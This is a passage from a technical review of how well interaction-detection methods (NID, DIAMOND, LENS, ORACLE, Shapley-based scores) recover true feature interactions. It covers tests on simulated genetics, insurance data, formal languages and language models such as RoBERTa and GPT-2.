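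Wrong labels can also give a detector credit for its mistakes. If a network computes x₆ + x₇ with hidden units that take both features as input, NID gives the pair a positive strength. A test that labels the pair as an interaction then counts this false positive as correct.

Gao and Sun measured interaction strength with their own score, so interactions that partly average out look weaker in this audit than they are. The choice of score doesn't matter for the two additive pairs, because no definition of interaction strength should give them a positive value.

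### Networks wired by genes

In genetics, an interaction between two variants can affect disease risk even if neither variant has an effect alone. *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks* (van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detectors can recover such interactions from networks whose wiring follows gene annotations. Each feature is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and it connects only to units for the genes that variant belongs to, so these networks lack most of the weights an ordinary network would have.

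The researchers compared NID with two methods that use attribution scores. DFIM changes one variant and measures how much the attribution scores of the other variants change. PathExplain uses a version of Integrated Hessians. To save time, the researchers applied both methods to only the 100 most important variants in a network. They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one and drops sharply when false pairs rank first.

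The first simulator, GAMETES, produced pairs of variants that affected the outcome only through their interaction. This makes training hard, because neither variant improves a network's predictions on its own. The two versions of the network encoded the variants differently, and both predicted better than chance in only 142 of 280 runs. The researchers limited their analysis to these runs.

| Method | Average score | Score when the network's prediction AUC was at least 0.6 |
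|---|---|---|
| DFIM | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| PathExplain | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NID | 0.63 | 0.89 |

This suggests that most of the misses come from networks that had learned little. The evidence isn't conclusive, because simulations with stronger interactions are easier for both the network and the detector. Even so, NID's 0.89 shows that weights alone can reveal a pure interaction once a network has learned it.

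MB-MDR, a statistical method, outperformed the network-based methods at finding these pairs in most simulations. It tests every pair directly on the data, so it doesn't depend on a network first learning the pair in training.

The wiring also limited what the networks could learn. Prediction accuracy dropped significantly when the interacting variants belonged to different genes. No gene unit receives both variants then, so the network has to combine them in a later layer. If the network combines the gene units' outputs only in the weighted sum that produces the logit, variants from different genes can't interact on the logit scale.

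The second simulator, EpiGEN, generates more realistic genomes. In 288 of its 384 simulations, some variants also had effects of their own. The results depended on the kind of interaction:

- **Multiplicative, exponential and joint-dominant:** the networks learned these best, in that order, but LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, detected the pairs most accurately. MB-MDR and Epiblaster, another statistical method, could not detect the multiplicative pairs.
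- **Joint-recessive:** every method struggled, and the best score was 0.39, for MB-MDR.

The recessive interactions are probably hard to detect because so few people have the required genotypes. A joint-dominant interaction requires at least one copy of each variant, and a joint-recessive one requires two copies of each. For two independent variants with a frequency of 30%, about 26% of people meet the first condition and 0.8% meet the second.

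In these simulations, accurate predictions were weaker evidence that a network had learned the interaction. A network could predict well from the variants' separate effects, so detection scores were generally lower than with GAMETES at the same prediction accuracy. Giving each variant three inputs, one for each possible number of copies, improved detection on EpiGEN but worsened it on GAMETES.

### Agreement without a known formula

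van Hilten and colleagues then applied the methods to genetic data from 66,280 people, about half of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. Nobody knows which interactions are real in these data, so the researchers checked whether the methods agreed. They combined eight rankings, from the three detectors on two networks each and from two scores of LightGBM. Three variants in the gene NOD2 came out on top, all of them already linked to the disease.

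This is good evidence that the networks use these variants, but weak evidence for any interaction between them. The researchers calculated a variant's score by adding the scores of all its pairs, so two methods can agree on a variant without agreeing on a single pair. A variant with a strong main effect could also rank high under every method if each method counts part of that effect as an interaction. Some of the lists are consistent with this. On one network, one variant appeared in all of PathExplain's top 100 pairs, and another appeared in 99 of DFIM's.

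Overlap with earlier research is also weak evidence that a method detects interactions, because a method can score highest without looking for them. The researchers checked each method's top 100 variants against a database of variants linked to Crohn's disease, one of the two main forms of the condition. The LightGBM score that measures only the importance of single variants had the largest overlap, with 62 variants, compared with 23 or 24 for NID.

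Agreement also can't reveal errors that the methods share. The three detectors were applied to the same two networks, so all three could list a false interaction that a network had learned. A more informative follow-up test used logistic regression on people outside the training set to check each of the top pairs from seven methods, and found seven significant interactions. These results are about how the variants relate to the disease, and don't show whether a detector described its network correctly.

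### Calculating the answer from the network

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, calculate the correct answer from the trained network itself, so their test does not depend on whether the network learned the formula behind the data. For each pair of features, they average the network's output at each combination of values and subtract the main effects. A detector should reproduce the size of the interaction that remains. A pair that interacts in the network but not in the formula therefore counts as a true interaction.

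The detector ORACLE divides each feature's range into a few intervals. It then approximates the network's outputs on the data by a sum of tables, one for each feature and one for each pair, and fits all the entries together by least squares. After removing any remaining main effects from the pair tables, it scores each pair by the root mean square of its table. ORACLE evaluates the network only on the rows in the data, not on combinations of feature values that never occur.

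One study compared ORACLE with five Shapley-based estimators on a formula with five binary features, a data set on aircraft wing noise with five features, and a benchmark with about eight features. ORACLE's rankings were usually closest to the target, and they transferred best between two networks of different sizes trained on the same data. Some of the Shapley-based estimators did as well or slightly better on a measure of how much interaction strength a user could capture by choosing three of the top pairs.

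The comparison favours ORACLE because the target is defined in the same way as its own scores. Shapley-based scores average over contexts and measure a different quantity, so they can disagree with the target without being wrong. The test is also small, since five features form only ten pairs, and the main measure uses the top five.

On the wing-noise data, ORACLE's ranking of the feature pairs scored 0.909, where 1 is perfect. A simpler version that averaged the outputs separately for each pair scored 0.986. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.980 with five intervals per feature and 0.853 with nine, because finer grids leave few rows in each cell. Locating the interaction was harder than ranking the pairs. When the researchers marked the strongest tenth of the cells in ORACLE's tables and in the target, the overlap score was 0.20, so only about a third of the marked cells matched.

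Correlation between features can by itself give the target an interaction that the network lacks, because the target averages over rows that share the given values, as masking with conditional draws does. The limitations that Kim and colleagues list for their method include strong dependence between features and interactions of more than two features.

They also tried ORACLE on image and text models, using numbers from the models' internal representations as features, and found it less competitive. They attribute this to the way these representations mix information, and recommend the method for features that each have a clear meaning. Using pixels as features instead would make the pair tables very large, with about 4.9 million coefficients for a 28 by 28 image at five intervals per pixel.

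## Interactions that a second training run does not reproduce

Because training also fits noise, nearly every pair of features gets a score above zero, even when the data contain no interactions. In that case, anyone who reports the top ten pairs reports ten false interactions. A ranking therefore needs a rule for how many pairs to keep.

The number of pairs makes this harder. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that the risk of false findings grows with the number of comparisons. If none of the 1,225 pairs among fifty features interact, about 61 of them will still pass a test at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most

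0.05k / (m · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)),

and keeps the first k pairs. This holds the false discovery rate to 5% even if the p-values depend on each other, as they do when they all come from the same model.

### Refitting the model many times

One way to get a p-value for an interaction score is to compare it with the scores that noise alone produces. Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model to the data and use it to simulate new target values, which have main effects but no interactions. They then train the original kind of model on the simulated targets and score every pair of features again, repeating the process B times. If a pair's real score exceeds all B of its simulated scores, its p-value is 1/(B + 1).

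This lower limit on the p-value makes the test very slow. To keep three pairs out of 1,225, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure needs p-values of about 0.000016, and Gao and Sun calculate that this takes about 63,000 refits. At seven seconds per refit, the test would take five days. When they used 100 refits with H², the normalized partial dependence score, the procedure kept no pair in any of 440 runs.

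Another version of the test estimated smaller p-values by fitting a normal curve to the 100 scores. On data with fifty features and three pairs that truly interact, this version reported 74 pairs on average, and more than 95% of them were false. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features, whose H² can be high in one fit and low in the next.

### Artificial features as a control

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of false pairs from a single training run. Its method, DIAMOND, gives the network an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals. But they contain no information about the target beyond what the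 original features provide. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must therefore be false, and the number of such pairs with high scores indicates how many false pairs to expect among the originals.

Suppose *a* false pairs of two irrelevant features score above some cutoff, along with *b* false pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant feature. Replacing irrelevant features with their knockoffs should not change the scores. The first kind should then produce about 2*a* high-scoring pairs with one knockoff and *a* with two. The second kind should produce about *b* pairs with one knockoff, because only the irrelevant feature can be replaced without losing the signal. Subtracting the number of pairs with two knockoffs from the number with one gives (2*a* + *b*) − *a* = *a* + *b*, the expected number of false pairs among the original features. DIAMOND divides this by the number of original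 pairs above the cutoff to estimate the proportion that are false. If 20 original pairs, 5 pairs with one knockoff and 1 pair with two score above the cutoff, the estimate is (5 − 1)/20 = 0.2. The method uses the lowest cutoff at which the estimate doesn't exceed the user's target.

This count misses false pairs in which both features have main effects. Many detectors give such pairs high scores, but knockoffs have no main effects, so pairs that contain them do not get high scores for the same reason. DIAMOND therefore runs a regression that predicts each pair's score from the importance of its two features, and uses only the part of the score that the regression does not explain. Chen and colleagues found that the false discovery rate exceeded the target without this step.

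With this regression, DIAMOND kept its false discovery rate below the target of 0.2 on the ten NID formulas for every type of model tested, even with badly made knockoffs, though it then found fewer true pairs. But all ten formulas contain interactions. Gao and Sun ran DIAMOND's code on additive data with fifty features, where every reported pair is false. It reported at least one pair in 90% of runs with XGBoost and 65% of runs with a network, so its false discovery rates were 0.90 and 0.65. In 96% of the false pairs from XGBoost, both features had main effects, so the regression evidently doesn't remove the problem completely. Gao and Sun were testing a competitor's method, but a faulty setup is less likely because their runs on the ten formulas gave false discovery proportions of 0.07 to 0.10, in line with the original results.

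On real data, Chen and colleagues looked for interactions among 36 measurements of proteins and histone marks in fruit fly embryos. Three of the network's top five pairs were on a list of known physical interactions. Chen and colleagues explain another pair, the proteins Twist and Zeste, by pointing to six other proteins that interact with both. This is weak support, because two features can share a partner without interacting with each other. They acknowledge that DIAMOND can't distinguish direct interactions from these indirect ones.

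### Comparing two independent models

LENS, the method that Gao and Sun propose, trains two models with the same algorithm on separate parts of the data. It computes each pair's interaction table in both models and ranks the pairs by the energy of the first model's table. The test then measures how much of that table the second model reproduces:

θ = average of (first table × second table) / average of (first table)²,

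where the multiplication is cell by cell.

In the small table from the beginning, one cell was 130 instead of the additive value of 90. Its interaction table has an energy of 88.9, and its strength is the square root of that, 9.4. If the second model has 110 in that cell, every entry of its interaction table is half as large, so θ is 0.5 and the reproduced strength is 4.7. If the second model instead adds the extra 40 to the cell directly above, its interaction table has the same energy and therefore the same strength, but θ is −0.5 because the pattern of the interaction is different.

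The comparison works because the two models fit different noise. Their errors are independent, so the products of those errors average to zero. The energy of a single model squares the errors, so they always add to the score.

LENS keeps a pair only if the reproduced strength is significantly greater than each of three limits:

- a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs
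- 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions

To test this, LENS calculates θ for each row in a third split of the data that was not used to train either model, and uses the variation between rows to get a p-value. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to all the pairs. Two training runs are enough because the p-values depend on the number of rows, not the number of refits. Testing 1,225 pairs took about four minutes.

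The table compares LENS with DIAMOND on synthetic data with fifty features, over 20 runs each. For additive data, it gives the share of runs in which the method reported any pair. The other rows give the share of true pairs found, followed by the false discovery proportion.

| Data | LENS, XGBoost | LENS, network | DIAMOND, XGBoost | DIAMOND, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, independent features | 10% | 0% | 90% | 65% |
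| Additive, with correlated copies | 5% | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Three true pairs | 1.00 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.93 / 0.14 |
| One true pair, with correlated copies | 1.00 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 0.03 | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

Gao and Sun also ran the additive tests with 10 and 30 features. Across all three sizes, the network version of LENS returned no pair in any of the 60 runs with independent features, and one pair in 9 of the 60 runs with correlated features.

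On the ten formulas, LENS reported no false pairs. Of the true pairs with a strength above 2%, it found 91% using XGBoost and all of them using networks, while DIAMOND found 45–47%. The 2% cutoff favours LENS because it matches LENS's own minimum strength. With a 1% cutoff, LENS still found 76–81% of the true pairs, and DIAMOND found 38%.

### Errors that both models share

The minimum strength of 2% is essential. When Gao and Sun removed it and kept the other two limits, the network version reported an average of 403 pairs on additive data with fifty features, a third of all pairs. Both networks had learned the same faint artefacts, so the second reproduced the first almost perfectly. The reproduced strength of the median false pair was only 0.16% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for the true pairs in the three-pair data. The two relative limits couldn't exclude the artefacts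 because there were no real interactions to compare them with.

Models can share such errors because they come from the algorithm and not from the sample. Suppose the true function is ax₁ + bx₂, with features equal to −1 or 1, and a decision tree has room for only three leaves. If it splits on x₁ first and then on x₂ only where x₁ is 1, it computes

ax₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂.

Every new sample leads to the same tree, so the false interaction replicates every time. Correlated features also cause shared errors, because two models trained by the same algorithm tend to extrapolate in the same way to feature combinations that never occur.

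Gao and Sun chose 2% in separate pilot runs because it was the smallest value they tried that kept false pairs off the lists. The results are sensitive to this choice. With a minimum of 1%, the network version reported a pair in 45% of the additive runs. The tests show that 2% works for these models on these kinds of data, but another algorithm could produce larger artefacts. The statistical guarantee doesn't help in choosing the minimum, since it covers only whether the reproduced strength exceeds the chosen limits.

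Checking only that a pair is also strong in the second model doesn't prevent false pairs either. When Gao and Sun required both models' tables to exceed the minimum but didn't compare the tables with each other, the XGBoost version reported false pairs in every additive run.

### French motor insurance

Gao and Sun also applied LENS to 678,013 French motor insurance policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. They used XGBoost ensembles to predict the logarithm of the claim rate, and repeated the analysis on five random splits of the data. The table shows five of the pairs. Bonus-malus is a driver's no-claims rating, and density is the population density where the driver lives.

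| Pair | Average rank | Average share reproduced | Lowest and highest share | Splits in which LENS kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age, brand | 1.0 | 90% | 78% to 106% | 5 |
| Vehicle age, region | 4.6 | 10% | 3% to 21% | 0 |
| Bonus-malus, region | 5.4 | 20% | 0% to 44% | 1 |
| Bonus-malus, density | 14.2 | 43% | −12% to 130% | 1 |
| Brand, fuel | 20.0 | 99% | 59% to 159% | 5 |

In the first split, the pair of vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its interaction table. Most of the interaction concerned new cars, for which the first model had learned a separate correction for each region, each based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars. The second model's corrections were about the same size but matched the first model's in hardly any region. A user who kept the top five pairs from either ranking could easily have included this one.

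The top pair, car brand and car age, did appear in both models. New cars of brand B12 had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older cars of the same brand. The two models' corrections for new B12 cars were +0.85 and +0.70 on the log scale.

Selecting pairs by replication also improved predictions. With 20,000 policies per model, adding the pairs from LENS to an additive model lowered its Poisson deviance, an error measure suited to claim counts, from 0.3159 to 0.3132 on new policies. Adding the same number of top-ranked pairs lowered it only to 0.3141.

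One successful replication doesn't guarantee another. The reproduced share for bonus-malus and density ranged from −12% to 130% across the splits, and LENS kept the pair once. On 10,459 credit applications, LENS kept two pairs on average, and the lists from different splits shared only about 5% of their pairs. Gao and Sun consider this an honest result when every interaction is weak, but someone who ran the method once would still have a list that the next split didn't support.

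### False copies of a true interaction

When features are strongly correlated, a pair can appear reliably across training runs even though the data-generating function doesn't contain it. Gao and Sun generated data with one interaction, x₁x₂, and added noisy copies of both features, x₃ and x₄, with a correlation of 0.9. With fifty features, the XGBoost version of LENS returned the true pair and two false proxy pairs, such as x₁ and x₄, in 19 of 20 runs. The network version returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across the three sizes.

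The proxies can be real interactions of the fitted function. Suppose a model has learned

⅞x₁x₂ + ⅛x₁x₄

instead of x₁x₂. Since x₄ is nearly equal to x₂, the mistake costs only about 0.3% of the interaction's variance, so training hardly corrects it. Yet x₁ and x₄ do interact in this function, at a seventh of the strength of the true pair. That is also about the strength that Gao and Sun measured for the XGBoost proxies. Replication can't expose the proxy, because a second model of the same type makes the same substitution.

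Raising the minimum strength to 10% eliminates nearly all the proxies, but it also loses 84% of the pairs above 2% in the ten formulas. Training the second model with a different algorithm might work better, because the networks rarely learned the proxies. Gao and Sun suggest this but haven't tried it, and note that it would also reject true interactions that only one of the algorithms can learn.

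### Models with nearly equal accuracy

Two training runs produce only two of the many models that fit the data well. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much interaction scores vary within this set.

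Li and colleagues base their score on prediction error. The score is φ₁₂ − φ₁ − φ₂, where φ₁ is the increase in error after shuffling the first feature across the rows, φ₂ is the increase for the second feature, and φ₁₂ is the increase for both. With some measures of error, the score can be nonzero even for an additive function. For example, if a model computes x₁ + x₂ perfectly and the features are independent with variance 1, the score is 2 − 1.41 − 1.41 = −0.83 under root-mean-square error, which the paper uses to illustrate the method.

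They trained a network to predict reoffending from six features of 7,214 defendants in Florida. With ε set to 0.05, they then looked for other accurate models in three ways. The first method multiplied the network's inputs by different factors until the error reached the limit. The second made small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights, and the third trained new networks from different random starting weights. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for three of the 15 feature pairs.

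| Pair | Rescaled inputs | Changed weights | New random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race | −0.0009 to 0.0021 | −0.0003 to 0.0001 | −0.000008 to 0.000006 |
| Prior offences, juvenile crime | −0.0068 to 0.0026 | −0.0002 to 0.0002 | −0.000021 to 0.000019 |
| Gender, current charge | −0.0136 to 0.0037 | −0.0004 to 0.0002 | −0.000020 to 0.000016 |

Over all 15 pairs, the ranges from rescaled inputs were roughly 80 to 480 times as wide as those from new random starts. Li and colleagues present the wider range as an advantage of their search, but their search looks for extreme models that ordinary training might never produce. Its range shows what the accuracy limit allows, while the range from new random starts shows how much the scores vary when training is repeated on the same data. That variation was tiny, but so were the scores, and every pair had both positive and negative scores. These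 networks therefore provide no evidence of a consistent interaction for any pair.

According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, researchers study Rashomon sets in the hope that some of the models reflect the process that generated the data. A wide range makes that more likely, but doesn't show which models do. Li and colleagues also trained a network on one of ArchDetect's AND functions, where NID did little better than guessing. For every pair of features they examined, they found models in the Rashomon set that exceeded their interaction threshold, even though one of the pairs doesn't interact in the true function. A search can't distinguish pairs that interact from pairs that don't if it can find an accurate model with an interaction for both.

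### Interactions that training misses

A second training run can also fail to reproduce an interaction that is in the data. This can happen with exclusive-or rules because neither feature predicts the output alone. If the data also contain irrelevant features, training can settle into any of many local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights improves. In experiments with small data sets, the number of local optima grew exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. Removing hidden units and features during training helped networks reach better solutions.

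An interaction passes a replication test only if both models learn it. If each training run has an independent 50% chance of learning it, both runs will learn it only 25% of the time. A 50% chance is plausible, since only about half the runs succeeded in van Hilten and colleagues' simulations of purely interacting gene variants.

LENS also trains each model on only a third of the data, which makes weak interactions harder to learn. On the French policies, it listed an average of 6.6 pairs when each model was trained on 20,000 policies, and 12 when each was trained on about 184,000. A pair may therefore be missing only because the algorithm needed more data.

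### Judging a single network

Replication tests a learning procedure, meaning an algorithm applied to samples of a certain size from a certain population. If a pair of features passes, the procedure learned their interaction twice, in a similar form and at a meaningful strength. This is good evidence that the interaction isn't sampling noise, but both runs could still share an artefact or have learned a proxy.

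Replication is much less informative about one particular model. The interaction between vehicle age and region did not reflect a real pattern in the French data, but it was a real part of the first model's fitted function. Its strength of 0.060 on the log scale corresponds to about 6% of the predicted claim rate. If an insurer had used that model to set prices, owners of new cars would have paid more or less depending on their region. For an audit of those prices, the relevant evidence is the first model's own interaction table, including the pair that failed to replicate.

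The reverse error can occur when an analyst runs LENS and then trains a final model on all the data. The final model is a third fitted function, which the test did not examine. The pairs that passed will probably appear in it, but it can also contain spurious interactions of its own, and finding those requires measuring the final model's interactions directly.

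## Whether interaction scores reveal the computation inside

A score calculated only from a network's inputs and outputs can show which features interact in the function the network has learned, but not how the network combines them. Two networks can compute the same function through different steps, and the score would be the same for both.

### One function, several wirings

One network might compute x₁x₂ with a single unit that multiplies its two inputs. Another might use two units that square their totals:

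x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4.

The mixed difference of the output is 1 in each network as both features go from 0 to 1. The networks' Hessian entries, partial dependence surfaces and Shapley-based scores are also identical. Testing more inputs can't tell the networks apart, because they give the same output for every input.

Changing a hidden unit's value while the network runs distinguishes the two networks. Holding the multiplying unit at 0 removes the whole interaction. In the network with two squaring units, holding the second at 0 leaves (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which still has a mixed difference of 0.5. Each squaring unit contributes half of the interaction, along with main effects that cancel when the second unit's output is subtracted from the first's.

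A network can also compute the same product in different orders. For x₁x₂x₃x₄, it can first form x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, or first form x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. With all four features at 1 and baselines of 0, each masking score gives all six pairs the same value, so the scores can't be used to determine which products the network formed first. This matters for language models because researchers often hope to use interactions to learn how a model groups the words of a sentence.

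Masking scores also can't distinguish two functions that agree on the masked inputs. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂ when both features are 0 or 1, but the two functions differ at most values in between. Scores computed from the weights depend on how the network's units are connected, but units that cancel each other out can inflate these scores.

### Networks trained on formal languages

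Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether interaction scores recover a rule that a network has almost certainly learned. They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones, and kept only those that reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. They call these networks "grey boxes" because the task limits what they can be doing, even though nobody has traced their internal steps.

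They used three languages:

- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols must be the same, and the rest are random. The only true dependency is between the first two symbols.
- **Nested brackets:** every round or square bracket must close in the right order, as in ([]). Each bracket depends on its partner.
- **Palindromes:** the second half must mirror the first. Each symbol depends on the one in the mirrored position.

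The reported results come from an LSTM, a network that reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It had one layer and a hidden state of 20 numbers.

For each symbol in a string, the researchers ranked all its interactions and noted the position of its true partner. They scaled that position from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest, then averaged it over symbols and strings. Random scores give an average of about 0.5.

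They compared seven scores: Archipelago, the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor, the squared Hessian entry, Integrated Hessians, the Hessian multiplied by the input, and group ablation, which is the change in output after removing both symbols. The table leaves out the two Hessian scores that need no baseline.

| Score | Identity rule: zero | Identity rule: well-formed strings | Identity rule: corrupted strings | Brackets: zero | Brackets: swapped type | Palindromes: zero | Palindromes: well-formed strings |
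|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.450 | 1.000 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.356 | 0.439 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 1.000 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.472 | 0.999 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.505 | 0.693 |

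The zero baseline replaces a symbol's internal representation with zeros, an input that did not occur in training. Most of the scores did poorly with it. On brackets, the Shapley interaction index was barely better than guessing with this baseline, but perfect with one that replaces round brackets with square ones and vice versa. The plain Hessian scored 0.93 on the identity rule but only 0.413 on brackets and 0.523 on palindromes.

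Swapping works well because changing the type of both brackets in a matching pair keeps the string well-formed, while changing only one does not. For a network that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others, the Shapley interaction index in ([]) is 4/3 for each of the two matching pairs and 1/3 for each of the other four pairs. Those four score above zero because they also interact in the fitted function, where a second error can't lower an output that is already 0. The ranking is right, but a user who reported every pair with a nonzero score would report all six.

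The swapping baseline requires knowing the language, so it would be little use on a network whose rule is unknown. Conditional draws, which replace missing brackets with ones that fit those still present, did nearly as well, scoring 0.989 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.991 for Shapley-Taylor. Jumelet and Zuidema were able to make these draws exactly because they could generate the whole language up to a certain length, which nobody can do for English.

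Archipelago never scored above 0.554 on brackets, whichever baseline the researchers used, and its best result on palindromes was 0.717. It was perfect on the identity rule, however, when the baselines came from corrupted strings. This is probably because the test ranked pairs by ArchAttribute, which restores only the pair and leaves every other symbol at its baseline. Under the identity rule, restoring the first two symbols of a corrupted string makes it well-formed, so the output rises from 0 to 1. If the baseline is already well-formed, the output stays at 1 and the pair scores 0. The test therefore doesn't show that ArchDetect fails on brackets or palindromes. For the ideal bracket network above, ArchDetect would give a matching pair a strength of 4 and every other pair a strength of 1.

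Group ablation did as well as the Shapley-based scores with the best baselines, although it doesn't measure non-additivity. For an additive function, its score is just the sum of the two features' effects. It succeeds on brackets because removing a matching pair leaves the string well-formed and removing any other pair doesn't. A high rank in this test is therefore evidence that a score identifies matching brackets in that language, but not that it would separate interactions from main effects elsewhere.

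Archipelago and Integrated Hessians were each perfect on the identity rule with one baseline, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that the methods "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions is too strong. But the two methods needed opposite baselines, and someone who didn't already know the rule couldn't have known which baseline to use.

### What perfect accuracy proves

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can reach 100% accuracy only by relying on the grammar. This is right for the identity rule, at least for the fitted function. For example, four strings might share an ending and begin with aa, bb, ab and ba. If the first two symbols had only separate effects on the logit, the logits for aa and bb would have the same sum as those for ab and ba. The network couldn't then accept the first two strings and reject the others, so a network that classifies all such strings correctly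 must contain the interaction.

The argument is weaker for brackets. The researchers made each corrupted string by changing one bracket in a well-formed string to any other bracket. This always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one type, round or square. A network could therefore reach 100% by checking only that these numbers match for each type. It would wrongly accept ([)], but the data contained no such string.

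The scores are some evidence that the network didn't merely count. In the string ([]), swapping the types of the two opening brackets gives [(]), which has the right counts but the wrong nesting. A network that only counted would accept this string, just as it would accept the string after a swap of a true pair. The first bracket's interaction score with the second bracket would then equal its score with its partner, the last bracket. Many strings would produce ties like this, so an average rank of 1.000 would be very unlikely.

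The perfect result with swapped brackets supports the joint conclusion that the network follows the nesting and the score detects it. The result also helps explain the failures, because all the bracket scores come from one LSTM. If the Shapley interaction index recovers the partners with one baseline but not with another, the network did not cause the difference.

Neither result identifies the steps inside the network. The researchers also trained transformers, which compare all positions in a string directly instead of reading it in order, and observed similar results. They explain that the architecture matters little because the scores depend only on the network's inputs and outputs. Despite the similar scores, the two architectures process strings so differently that they probably don't recognize brackets by the same steps.

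### From brackets to English sentences

For a more realistic test, Jumelet and Zuidema used a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They limited the test to sentences of at most 14 tokens so that they could calculate the Shapley-based scores exactly.

English has no agreed list of true interactions, so the researchers used a parser to link each word to its "parent", the word it modifies or depends on. In "I mixed the sugar", for example, "sugar" depends on "mixed". They then checked how high each link ranked in the model's scores. The table gives the average rank on the same scale from 0 to 1.

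| Score | Zero | Padding token | Words drawn singly | Words drawn jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

A zero baseline had been one of the worst choices for the formal languages, but with RoBERTa it gave all four scores their best or second-best result. Drawing the missing symbols jointly from the data had worked well for brackets and perfectly for palindromes, but with RoBERTa, group ablation using this baseline did no better than a random ranking. A baseline that passes a test on a small artificial language may therefore be a poor choice for a large model. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "attribution generalisation problem" and leave it open.

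Most values in the table are well above 0.5, but 0.5 may be too easy a standard. A word's parent is often close to it in the sentence, so a score that simply favoured nearby words would also beat a random ranking. Agreement fell in longer sentences, with a correlation of −0.38 between rank and sentence length for group ablation with padding. The researchers expected this because a longer sentence offers more competing words.

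They also measured the correlation between how closely the extracted structure matched each sentence's syntax and how acceptable the model predicted the sentence to be. It was 0.14, which they take to mean that the extracted structure only partly drives the model's prediction. This is weak evidence either way, because if RoBERTa relied on the parse of every sentence, acceptable or not, the match could be equally close for both kinds and the correlation would be near zero.

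In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden ones, on text from Wikipedia. For each pair of tokens, they calculated a Shapley-Taylor score for every number in the model's output and combined these scores into one measure of interaction strength. In both models, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart, and also when the pair was further from the token being predicted, so they compared only pairs that matched on both distances.

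Singhvi and colleagues then measured whether words that are close in the parse interact more strongly. In GPT-2, the correlations between syntactic distance and interaction ranged from −0.05 to −0.09. All had the expected sign, but even the largest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. In BERT, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to +0.04. The researchers describe the GPT-2 correlations as strong, which is hard to justify for such a small effect.

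*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reported the opposite, that BERT's interactions follow syntax more closely than GPT-2's. Both versions used the same models and text source, but the preprint cut sentences at 50 tokens and the published paper at 20. The published paper also estimated the scores by sampling random orders of the tokens. If choices like these can reverse the comparison, it is weak evidence about how either model handles syntax.

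The results on idioms are better evidence. Singhvi and colleagues compared idioms such as "close call", whose words change meaning when combined, with expressions such as "near miss", whose words keep their meaning. Both kinds are common phrases, so frequent co-occurrence alone should affect them equally. Tokens in the idioms interacted more strongly in both models. In Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, interactions were stronger around consonant-vowel boundaries than around boundaries between two consonants. This fits phonetics, since the consonants next to a vowel affect how it sounds.

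The scores measure how the output responds when tokens are missing, so they support a claim about the fitted function, although Singhvi and colleagues present such results as information about how models represent structure internally. GPT-2's predictions depend on "close" and "call" together in a way that separate effects can't explain, but these scores can't show whether a particular layer or unit represents the idiom.

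### The claim that networks encode a few symbols

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the much stronger claim that trained networks encode a small number of symbolic interactions. Each interaction is an AND over some features, such as the words "green" and "hand" in "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. It adds a fixed amount to the output if all of those features are present, and nothing otherwise.

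Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) measure interactions with Harsanyi dividends. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, they build their case on the fact that these dividends reproduce the network's output on every masked input, which is true for any function. Ten features, for example, give 1,024 masked inputs, and the dividends together with the constant term are also 1,024 numbers, so they can reproduce any set of outputs exactly, even random ones.

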